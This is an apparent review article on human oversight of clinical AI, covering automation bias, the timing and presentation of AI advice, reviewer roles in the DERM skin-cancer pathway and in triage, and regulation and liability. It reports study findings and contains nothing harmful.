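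The study also found that a chatbot's second opinion can be influenced by the physician's own answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier version of the paper (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), reports that the system was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers. But in 48% of sampled cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI hadn't seen any answers, its list contained all three diagnoses from a comparable physician in only 3% of cases. The AI's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the physician is right. A service could avoid this problem by storing the AI's answer before the physician enters anything. Image software such as DERM avoids it because it receives only the image.

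*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is still the most useful experiment on whether reviewers catch more errors when they make a decision before seeing the machine's answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the software's results alongside the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional decision. The accuracy figures below are for the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree.

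| | Alongside | After a provisional decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed when the software flagged a finding | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the software was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the software was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

Radiologists who decided before seeing the software's answer were slightly better at resisting its wrong results and slightly worse at using its right ones, but with so few participants, these differences in accuracy are uncertain. There is stronger evidence that they rarely changed their minds. The eight radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 decisions, although they had initially disagreed with the software about 20 times as often. Deciding first kept their judgement independent but removed most of the software's influence, both helpful and harmful.

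Deciding before seeing the machine's answer seems to add little time. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, deciding first took about a minute longer on a ten-minute case, or 92 seconds longer when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure.

Patients and clinicians seem to prefer that the clinician form an opinion before consulting AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, but not if the doctor had formed an opinion first. Skin specialists, GPs and mole photographers interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* preferred to consult AI after making a decision, often to confirm it. Using AI this way is a weak safeguard, because a clinician who wants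 confirmation may pay little attention when the AI disagrees.

For a reviewer whose job is to catch the software's errors, it is still better to decide before seeing its answer. The reviewer gives up some help from the software, but the service has a reviewer because it wants more than the software's opinion.

### A label, a score, a box or a source

How the machine presents its answer also affects how much weight reviewers give it. In the experiment with dog X-rays, the AI results showed a confidence percentage for every finding, plus a red flag if it was 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw the results alongside the X-ray reported 20% of findings just below the cut-off (55–59%) and 48% of those just above it (60–65%). Radiologists who decided before seeing the results reported 25% and 40%. Some of the jump therefore reflects what was in the X-rays, but the flag appears to have roughly doubled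 it, even though the results also showed the exact percentage.

Bernstein and colleagues varied two other features. In one session, the software's "abnormal" results came with a box around the suspicious area. The researchers also told radiologists either that the result would stay in the patient's record or that it would be deleted.

| | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
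| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on record, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept on record, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed the software's result would be deleted, perhaps because no one could later see that they had overruled it. Showing boxes on some X-rays reduced the number of cancers they missed on others, which had no box because the software had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort, which they could spend on the unmarked X-rays. But the session with boxes always came last, so the improvement may have come from practice with the same 90 images. A box can also do harm if it is in the wrong place, as it was for many of the 93 correct recalls that Warren and colleagues' panels dismissed.

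A confidence score helps if it is low when the answer is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

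This is the most promising countermeasure in the recent trials, though it may help less in a real service. Other models are probably better at spotting errors that researchers plant in ChatGPT's advice than errors ChatGPT makes by itself, because models often make the same mistakes. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

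Cited sources can make a machine's wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an AI assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions and then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

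The sources may not have caused all of that difference, because physicians rated them after reading CORA's answer, and someone already persuaded by the answer may read a source more generously. Still, the result shows that a physician who checks the citations can end up with the wrong answer.

Showing clinicians an explanation of the machine's answer has also had poor results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning did not undo the influence of its biased answers. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* mentions a study in which explanations made clinicians more confident but no more accurate,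 which is probably worse for a reviewer than having no explanation.

### Should dermatologists see only broad categories?

Earnshaw and colleagues propose that DERM show dermatologists only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign". They are concerned about automation bias because DERM's exact label matched the biopsy less than a third of the time. A dermatologist who reads "squamous cell carcinoma" might stop considering other diagnoses that the broader label "malignant" leaves open.

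The proposal is sensible but untested, and the study gives no direct evidence that the labels misled anyone. Dermatologists could see DERM's label and were still correct about twice as often as DERM, so they can't have been following it closely. They might have done better without the label, but nobody has made that comparison.

Broad categories would also leave some problems in place. The invasive melanoma that DERM labelled actinic keratosis would appear as "premalignant", which is just as falsely reassuring. "Malignant" would still be wrong for many harmless lesions, because DERM reports the most serious diagnosis it can't exclude. It would also no longer separate a possible melanoma from a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma, a distinction that affects how soon the patient should be seen. Wording such as "melanoma not ruled out" would describe the result more accurately and keep that distinction.

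None of this would affect the second reader, who sees only cases labelled "benign" under either system.

### When almost every case is harmless

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, as the experiment by Evans and colleagues suggested. Part of this prevalence effect is reasonable. Suppose a lesion has a feature that is ten times as common in cancers as in harmless lesions. If half of all lesions are cancers, the chance that this one is cancer is 91%. If only 1 in 367 is, as among the discharges in the earlier example, the chance is under 3%. A reader who has learned that nearly everything is harmless will need stronger evidence before flagging a lesion, and so will miss the subtler cancers.

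In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists reread 758 mammograms from routine Swedish screening, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI score and markers. Half the mammograms came from women who had a cancer diagnosis within two years.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
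| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study, where half the women had cancer | 81% | 67% |
| Same study, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The first two rows involve different radiologists, and the original radiologists had more information about each woman, so prevalence isn't the only possible cause of the difference. The effect of the AI is clearer, because the same three radiologists read the same mammograms with and without it. The AI's threshold came from an earlier study and gave it the same specificity as the average radiologist in ordinary screening. The AI moved the three radiologists towards its own balance of missed cancers and false alarms. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found.

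A dermatologist doing second reads is subject to both influences, because cancer is very rare in the queue and the software has called every case benign. If they read 50 cases a week and one in 367 is a cancer the software missed, they would see a cancer about every seven weeks. They might never learn whether a decision to discharge a patient was correct.

Yet second readers have overturned between a quarter and two-fifths of DERM's discharges, the opposite of what the prevalence effect predicts. One likely reason is that overturning a discharge is easy, since a hospital dermatologist then assesses the patient. The prevalence effect could become a danger if a service pressed its second readers to refer fewer patients. The overturn rate also can't show whether readers overturn the right cases.

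### Inserting known cancers

A service could add images of known cancers to the reviewer's queue without identifying them. Airport security uses this method, inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage. No published medical trial seems to have tested whether the method makes reviewers better at finding real cases. Evans and colleagues added such images to measure radiologists' performance, not to improve it.

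Their results suggest that a few test cases wouldn't remove the prevalence effect. Cancer made up about 1% of the workload even with the inserted cases, and radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers. In the example of 6,598 discharges, adding 100 known cancers would raise the share to only 1.8%. Feedback after each missed test case might help more than raising the share of cancers, but that is also untested.

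The stronger reason to insert cases is to measure how good the reviewer is. A service can't estimate the reviewer's sensitivity from the real cancers in the queue, because there are only 18 and most would never be confirmed if the reviewer missed them. If the reviewer caught 80 of 100 test cancers, the service could estimate their sensitivity at roughly 71–87% on cancers like those. At £17 per read, the test would cost £1,700. The images should come from cancers that DERM has labelled benign, because obvious cancers would make the reviewer look better than they are. The company's NHS data already contain 100 such cancers.

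Besides the extra reading, the test would require staff to make sure that no test case generated a real appointment or letter. Reviewers who knew about the test might also become more cautious, and each increase of five percentage points in the overturn rate would send about 330 more people without cancer to the hospital.

Another option is to mix the cases DERM has flagged into the review queue, so that the reviewer no longer knows what DERM decided. With all 3,402 flagged cases included, 6% of the cases in the queue would be cancer. But the additional reads would cost about £58,000, and a dermatologist would again be reading every case.

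### Rejecting correct answers

Clinicians also reject software that is right. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, then showed them the AI's answer and let them change their own. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The next table compares them with the physicians who used CORA, counting only cases in which the clinician and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right.

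| | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Küper and colleagues | 1,245 of 1,384 (90%) | 82 of 569 (14%) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 61 of 171 (36%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

In both experiments, people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The CORA users were about equally prone to each error, but they had more than three times as many opportunities to reject correct advice as to accept incorrect advice. That ratio grows as the software improves.

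The lung pathology trial shows the same thing with more accurate software. Its published counts imply that pathologists gave a wrong final diagnosis in about 366 readings where the software was right, and switched from a right answer to the software's wrong one in only 12. Experiments with planted errors can give the opposite impression because the researchers make the software wrong in up to half the cases. These experiments measure how easily a wrong answer misleads people, but not how often that would happen in a hospital.

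Physicians can also gain little from a language model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of that shortfall may come from physicians asking the model poor questions rather than rejecting its answers.

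Reviewers seem more willing to accept an AI's "nothing wrong" than its "something wrong". In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, individual radiologists with AI changed their reading from suspicious to clear 168 times and from clear to suspicious only six times. The woman had cancer in 57 of the 168 cases changed to clear. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* reports a similar pattern for a dangerous bowel blockage in children. The software alone found 81.7% of cases on X-rays. Radiologists using it raised fewer false alarms, with specificity rising from 77.1% to 93.0%, but they found 47.6% of cases, compared with 49.7% without it.

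Which errors are more likely therefore depends on the reviewer's task. A panel deciding whether to uphold AI recalls mostly risks rejecting correct ones. Radiologists who see a "normal" label before they read a scan mostly risk accepting a wrong clearance. Second readers in the skin cancer pathway reverse the AI's decision unnecessarily far more often than usefully. The number of wrong discharges they accept is unknown, and a wrong discharge does more harm to a patient than an unnecessary reversal.

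Second readers of mammograms may also treat software differently from colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists marks made by either AI or another radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if it came from AI. Telling readers that the marks came from AI raised the share of readings they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. This might reflect healthy suspicion, but the AI's false alarms may also have been easier to recognise. Many were harmless calcium deposits, and readers rejected 29 of 46 of these.

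Missed cancers were harder to correct. Across all the readings, second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed. They also dismissed 13 of the 316 cancers that first readers had correctly marked. Reviewers who see someone else's marks evidently have more trouble noticing a missed cancer than accepting a mark that is already there.

Attitudes can also shift after a service starts using the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a US hospital system that introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. The software moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with the suspected clot marked. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. They disagreed with only 2–3% of its negative results throughout. Some of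 the gap between positive and negative results is expected, because negative results are usually right when most patients have no clot.

The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned when the software was right, or that they checked it less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no independent diagnosis for each scan. A hospital could find out by having experts reread a sample of the scans the software marked positive in each year, without knowing the software's answer. If radiologists were learning, they would reject fewer real clots in the second year and still reject most of the false alarms, whereas if they were deferring, they would accept more false alarms.

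## Who the reviewer is and what they may overturn

A reviewer who notices an error can correct it only if the service lets them change the decision in the direction needed. Services differ a lot in which changes they allow, in the reviewer's training and employer, and in how many colleagues share the case.

| Reviewer | Cases they see | What they can do | What they can't do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
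| Consultant dermatologist contracted by DERM's maker | DERM's proposed discharges | Send the patient to a hospital dermatologist | Cancel a false alarm |
| Hospital dermatologist | Cases DERM flagged or couldn't assess, and the second reader's reversals | Discharge, follow up or treat | Bring back a patient the service has already discharged |
| Pair of arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study | Proposed recalls, under each centre's rule | Confirm or dismiss the recall | Recall a woman nobody flagged |
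| Two or three senior readers in GEMINI | Women whom human readers cleared and the AI flagged | Recall the woman or leave her cleared | Cancel a recall the human readers made |
| Primary care physician reviewing g-AMIE | Every case | Edit the diagnosis and plan, or ask to see the patient | Order a test from the review screen |
| Emergency triage nurse | Every patient | Raise or lower the suggested urgency | In most hospitals, change it by more than one level |
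| Radiologist with US queue-reordering software | Every scan | Make any diagnosis | – |

### A reviewer on the company's payroll

The British Association of Dermatologists (BAD) has objected to the first arrangement in the table. Its *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Interventions* (2022) had welcomed AI that was properly regulated and governed. But in December 2022 the BAD wrote to NHS organisations that a consultant dermatologist still needed to confirm every benign result. It also wrote that the law required a consultant from the hospital's skin cancer team, or someone on that consultant's staff, to see each urgent patient.

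Skin Analytics' *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) quotes a follow-up letter that challenged who could act as the second reader. According to the letter, any doctor diagnosing these patients must work for the NHS hospital and belong to its multidisciplinary team, the group of specialists who discuss skin cancer cases together. A consultant who doesn't operate could be an "extended" member but would have to attend four times a year.

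In its first reply, Skin Analytics said no rule required a consultant to check the software. The company had introduced the second read to reassure hospitals and planned to remove it over the following year. In its second reply, it pointed out that its readers were NHS consultants on the official specialist register. The BAD had taken the employment rule from 2006 NICE guidance. NICE accepted in 2019 that this guidance was outdated, and in 2020 kept it for its clinical content, not as a description of how to organise services.

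Skin Analytics has the stronger argument about formal rules. But team membership would help the second reader by giving them regular discussion of what happened to patients. A contracted reader who overturns a discharge passes the patient to the hospital and may never learn the result. Skin Analytics already tracks the outcomes of these cases, so it could easily send them to its readers.

The readers' payment is a greater concern. Skin Analytics calculates DERM's sensitivity partly from the cancers that second readers send back and hospitals confirm, so the calculated sensitivity rises when readers overlook cancers. The company also charges for each read, so its incentives don't all favour overlooking them. The readers overturned about four in ten discharges in Birmingham and West Suffolk, which suggests they weren't protecting the product. However, a reader can send on many patients out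 of caution and still overlook subtle cancers. Inserting known cancers into the queue would test for this, and the hospital should run that test, not the company.

A hospital's own dermatologists have a conflict of interest too, because every discharge they overturn adds a patient to their department's queue. A contracted reader could be more willing to escalate, since the extra work falls to someone else.

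Companies can also help decide when the review ends. According to a Skin Analytics case study of a pilot in Birmingham, the hospital and the company planned to remove the company dermatologist's review after the pilot. The pathway had caught all eight cancers found between September 2022 and April 2023. With only eight cancers, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 67.6% to 100%, so these results alone couldn't justify the plan.

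### Training, and a second pair of eyes

Less experienced reviewers may add more false alarms than missed cancers. In Haenssle and colleagues' experiment, the least experienced dermatologists scored about ten percentage points lower than the most experienced on specificity, but only about two points lower on sensitivity. If the same gaps held among the 6,598 discharges in the earlier example, the least experienced reviewer would overturn about 640 more correct discharges than the most experienced, but miss less than one extra cancer. The gaps might differ for lesions that software has already cleared, which are probably harder to judge.

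A GP would make less sense as a second reader. GPs in Greater Manchester named the exact diagnosis far less often than dermatologists did, and every patient is in the pathway because a GP was worried. A second GP might well share that worry and send the patient on.

Adding a second reviewer can increase or reduce the number of cancers caught, depending on what happens when the two disagree. Take the earlier reviewer, who catches 80% of the 18 missed cancers and overturns 40% of correct discharges, and suppose a second one is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes:

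| | Cancers caught, of 18 | Correct discharges overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 14 | 2,632 |
| Two, and either can overturn | 17 | 4,211 |
| Two, and both must agree to overturn | 12 | 1,053 |

If each reviewer catches 80% of cancers and their mistakes are independent, letting either one overturn the machine cuts the chance of missing a cancer from 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), while requiring both to agree lowers the chance of catching it from 80% to 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Two dermatologists looking at the same photographs would share many mistakes, so the real differences would be smaller. The pairs in Warren and colleagues' study instead discussed each case and reached one decision. Discussion can bring out something only one person saw, but it also lets a confident colleague talk the other out of a correct doubt.

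### Escalating and dismissing

A reviewer who can only escalate can never lower the pathway's sensitivity, and a reviewer who can only dismiss can never lower its specificity. Let s be the software's sensitivity and c its specificity. If an escalating reviewer catches a share r of the missed cancers and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct clearances, then:

new sensitivity = s + (1 − s) × r

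new specificity = c × (1 − f)

If a dismissing reviewer correctly cancels a share g of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses a share d of the true ones, then:

new sensitivity = s × (1 − d)

new specificity = c + (1 − c) × g

Most of the argument about DERM concerns reviewers who can escalate cases. But the hospital dermatologists who review its referrals can dismiss them, and could easily miss more cancers than the software does. In the earlier example, DERM flags 582 of 600 cancers and misses 18. If dermatologists working remotely recognise 94.9% of cancers, the estimate Thomas and colleagues cite, they would miss about 30 of the 582. That number is probably too high, because cancers that software has flagged tend to be more obvious, and an unsure dermatologist can ask for follow-up instead of discharging the patient. Still, a hospital that audits only DERM's discharges could overlook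 the larger source of missed cancers.

A service that gives a reviewer both powers can't guarantee either figure. The reviewer may improve both, or may improve one while worsening the other, as the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study did when they used AI.

### Software that may only reorder the queue

US regulators have a category for triage software that does not reduce the clinician's authority. The rule, reproduced by FindLaw, covers radiology software that tells named clinicians when an urgent scan is ready for them. The software may not remove a case from the reading queue, mark the original image, or direct attention to a particular spot in it. Ordinary care continues alongside the software and "remains the default option for all cases". The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online code of regulations.

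One product in this category, listed by Innolitics, flags screening mammograms with suspicious findings so that radiologists can read them sooner. If the software misses a cancer, a radiologist still reads the mammogram, but later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes these products as providing no information from the image analysis other than the triage and the notification, so the radiologist isn't shown what the software detected.

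Some of these tools send a small preview of the scan to a specialist's phone. The FDA allowed this when it authorised the first one, Viz.ai's stroke software ContaCT, in 2018, but only for information. The previews are compressed, and the specialist must open the full images on a diagnostic viewer before deciding on the patient's care. The limit exists because a preview could persuade a busy specialist while leaving out detail that might contradict the alert.

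Under this rule, a manufacturer must show that its software triages effectively, for example by getting urgent scans read sooner. It doesn't have to show that radiologists catch the software's mistakes, which is reasonable as long as they read every scan with the same care. PRAIM gives some reason to doubt that they do, because its radiologists spent less time on scans tagged "normal". Even without a tag, radiologists can infer something similar when a scan stays at the bottom of a reordered queue.

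The boxes that PRAIM and MASAI used would not fit this category. US law has a separate category for software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose disease.

### Nurses who can change the urgency level

In emergency departments, the reviewer can change the AI's urgency level in either direction. A triage nurse ranks each arriving patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which affects how long the patient waits. Without AI, nurses often assign the wrong level. Brooks, in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, reports on a study of more than five million visits to 21 US hospitals in which 28.9% of patients were rated too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough.

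TriageGO, a tool that grew out of research at Johns Hopkins University, suggests a triage level within seconds. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and mode of arrival to predict three outcomes: hospital admission, emergency surgery, and intensive care or death. According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), the tool suggests level 1 or 2 when the risk of surgery, intensive care or death is high enough, and otherwise uses the chance of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the suggestion with a short written explanation and can choose a different level.

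*Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017) reports that nurses using an early version of the tool at Johns Hopkins Hospital accepted its suggestion 85% of the time and changed it 15% of the time, recording their reasons. One nurse there said that the tool might rate a patient a solid 4 when anyone looking at the patient could see they were sicker. The software lacks the information a nurse gets by looking at the patient.

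Brooks reports that most hospitals using the tool let the nurse move a patient's rating only one level up or down. This stops a nurse from sending a patient rated 2 to the slow queue. But if a patient rated 4 looks seriously ill, the nurse can't raise them to level 2, even though this is when the nurse's observation matters most. Hospitals could limit only the downgrades, though nobody seems to have tested this.

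Three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States introduced TriageGO between May 2021 and April 2023. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* gives the counts for the 180 days before and after:

| Final urgency level | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The median visit fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The original study, by Taylor and colleagues, also found that nurses using the tool recognised more of the patients who later needed intensive care or died in hospital. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports that critically ill patients moved to critical care more than two hours sooner.

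These are large improvements, but they come from a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and emergency departments were changing for other reasons as the pandemic eased. Several of the people behind the evidence also have a financial interest. Some of the 2026 paper's authors work for Danaher, the company behind TriageGO. ACEP Now's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) discloses that two of the tool's developers and Johns Hopkins are entitled to royalties.

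Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses who usually agreed with the software and nurses who often didn't. The high-agreement nurses generally did better than the AI alone, and the low-agreement nurses always did worse. If the software is fairly accurate, any nurse who is good at triage will often agree with it, even one who ignores it, so these results don't show that nurses should agree more. Taylor and colleagues similarly note that the high-agreement group may simply have been better clinicians.

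The comparison does say something about the overrides. When a nurse accepts a suggestion, the nurse and the software are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy has to come from the cases the nurse changed. Suppose the software is right for 80 of 100 patients:

| | Overrides | Errors fixed | Errors added | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse A | 10 | 6 | 2 | 84% |
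| Nurse B | 30 | 8 | 15 | 73% |

Nurse B fixes more errors than nurse A but also introduces far more. If the two groups in the study saw similar patients, the high-agreement nurses' overrides must have helped on balance and the low-agreement nurses' must have done harm. An emergency department could calculate the net effect of each nurse's overrides and use it in training. This figure would be much more informative than an overall override rate of 15%.

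Adding every nurse's opinion to the software's may not help. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by Epocrates, nurses predicted at triage whether patients would need admission. They identified 64.8% of those who did, compared with 70.8% for a machine learning model, and combining the two was no better than using the model alone. But predicting admission isn't the same as judging urgency, and a few nurses' overrides could be valuable even if the combined figure shows no improvement.

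Nurses may not know what their employer expects of them. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* found that the emergency nurses interviewed in China understood AI's benefits and risks but were unclear about their own responsibilities when using it. They had three to five minutes to assess each patient.

### What the law and professional bodies require

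The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit legal duty. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Developers must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

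Neither article requires a clinician to approve each result or bars the developer from paying the reviewer. A hospital could arguably comply by having a trained clinician monitor the software and intervene when something looks wrong.

The duty also doesn't yet apply to AI in medical devices. Under the original Act, it would start in August 2027 for these products and in August 2026 for the other high-risk uses the Act lists, which include emergency patient triage. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to as late as August 2028 for medical devices and December 2027 for the listed uses.

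In the United States, whether the FDA regulates the software depends partly on the clinician's role. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from medical device rules if the clinician can independently review the reasons for its advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* quotes FDA guidance that clinicians should be able to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment". In January 2026, the FDA revised its decision support guidance to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

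This approach treats a clinician's review as a substitute for some of the testing a regulator would otherwise require. That is a heavy responsibility for someone with a few minutes per patient, and clinicians may not review the system's reasons even when they can.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework on 13 October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical tasks. It isn't binding. According to a legal summary co-written by Kallur, the framework asks four questions:

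- What clinical function does the AI perform?
- What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, and under what oversight?
- Who is responsible for the risks and outcomes?

The framework's main principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Human review can therefore decrease as evidence builds up, and increase again if performance drops or the technology changes. The framework sets no figure for how much evidence is enough. Responsibility should depend on how much each party controlled, knew and could have prevented. By that standard, a second reader who sees only the cases DERM discharges shouldn't be blamed for DERM's false alarms.

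Some guidance is stricter about a particular use. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025) allows centres already using such software on GP referrals to continue only if clinicians also review the X-rays and the software is used under a proper evaluation.

### Whether clinicians can do the job

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks these rules rely too heavily on individual clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his argument, regulators leave some of the checking to hospitals, and hospitals without enough specialist staff leave it to the treating clinician. That clinician is then the last person who can catch flaws that nobody fixed earlier.

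Price argues that this defence is weak because most clinicians know little about how AI fails, are prone to automation bias, and are rushed, especially in poorly funded hospitals, which are also the least able to test the software themselves. As an example of a flaw, he cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings.

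Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls human review more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed review makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

A clinician looking at one patient at a time is very unlikely to notice a pattern of errors. Even if the software missed three times as many cancers in people with darker skin, a dermatologist doing second reads could work for years without seeing enough missed cancers to suspect it. Someone has to look at the combined results, so Gaube and colleagues separate real-time review of single cases from "systemic" monitoring of the software over many cases.

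Price's argument is weaker when the reviewer is reassessing one patient. The dermatologists in Greater Manchester needed to recognise skin cancer, but not to understand how DERM works, to find four cancers it had classified as benign. His points about training in AI matter more for a physician who has to judge whether a risk score is plausible than for a specialist who can examine the same lesion.

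In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians a clear and limited reviewing role, with training and continuing support. In the long term, he wants regulators to test AI on the assumption that clinicians will barely supervise it, and experts to check random samples once it is in use. He argues that such systems, unlike software that needs a specialist's approval, could bring specialist knowledge to places without specialists.

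Random checks can show that the software is getting worse, but unlike a second read, they help only the patients in the sample. In the earlier example, a 15% audit would at best catch the cancers of two or three of the 18 people whose cancers the software missed. A regulator who follows Price must either accept the remaining misses or require software that misses fewer.

In a commentary summarised by Duke Health, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen defend human review, subject to the four conditions mentioned earlier: knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. They want hospitals to plan for these conditions from the moment they buy the software until they stop using it, rather than depend on each clinician's vigilance.

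The four conditions help explain why a particular review fails. In the Boston study of AMIE, some clinicians had the authority to ignore its suggestions but hadn't had a chance to read them before the appointment. The emergency nurses may raise or lower the triage level, but most hospitals limit the change to one level. The second reader in Birmingham had 48 hours and a simple way to overturn a discharge, so that review met at least three of the conditions.

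But a review can meet these conditions and still go wrong. Warren and colleagues' arbitrators were experienced, worked in pairs and had the final say, yet they dismissed 93 correct recalls. Feedback is the most obvious omission from the list. Jeremiah Hinson, one of TriageGO's developers, told Brooks that nurses very rarely learn what happened to the patients they triaged, such as someone they rated a 4 who soon needed intensive care. A reviewer who never hears about such cases can keep making the same mistake, even with plenty of time and authority.

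### Blame for overruling an AI that was right

The reviewer's legal position may also affect which decisions they overturn. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a thyroid lump on ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A specialist who rejects it has to write down a justification and reassure the patient, and may be liable for the delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

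Experiments suggest that this fear is realistic. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked US adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient had suffered lasting harm. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, about 73% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, and 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, participants also sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI.

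Following the AI doesn't always reduce a doctor's risk of being held liable. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor's choice of drug dose harmed a patient. Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give standard treatment were judged favorably. When the AI had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment didn't protect the doctor as much. In both experiments, people judged short written cases without lawyers, expert witnesses or a discussion with other jurors, so the results don't predict verdicts.

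Reviewers who can dismiss an AI's warning face most of the risk. A radiologist who rejects an AI's recommendation to recall a patient leaves a record of that warning, while a second reader who overturns a discharge causes at most an unnecessary appointment. This could push reviewers to accept the AI's false alarms, which fits the finding that radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed the AI's result would be deleted.

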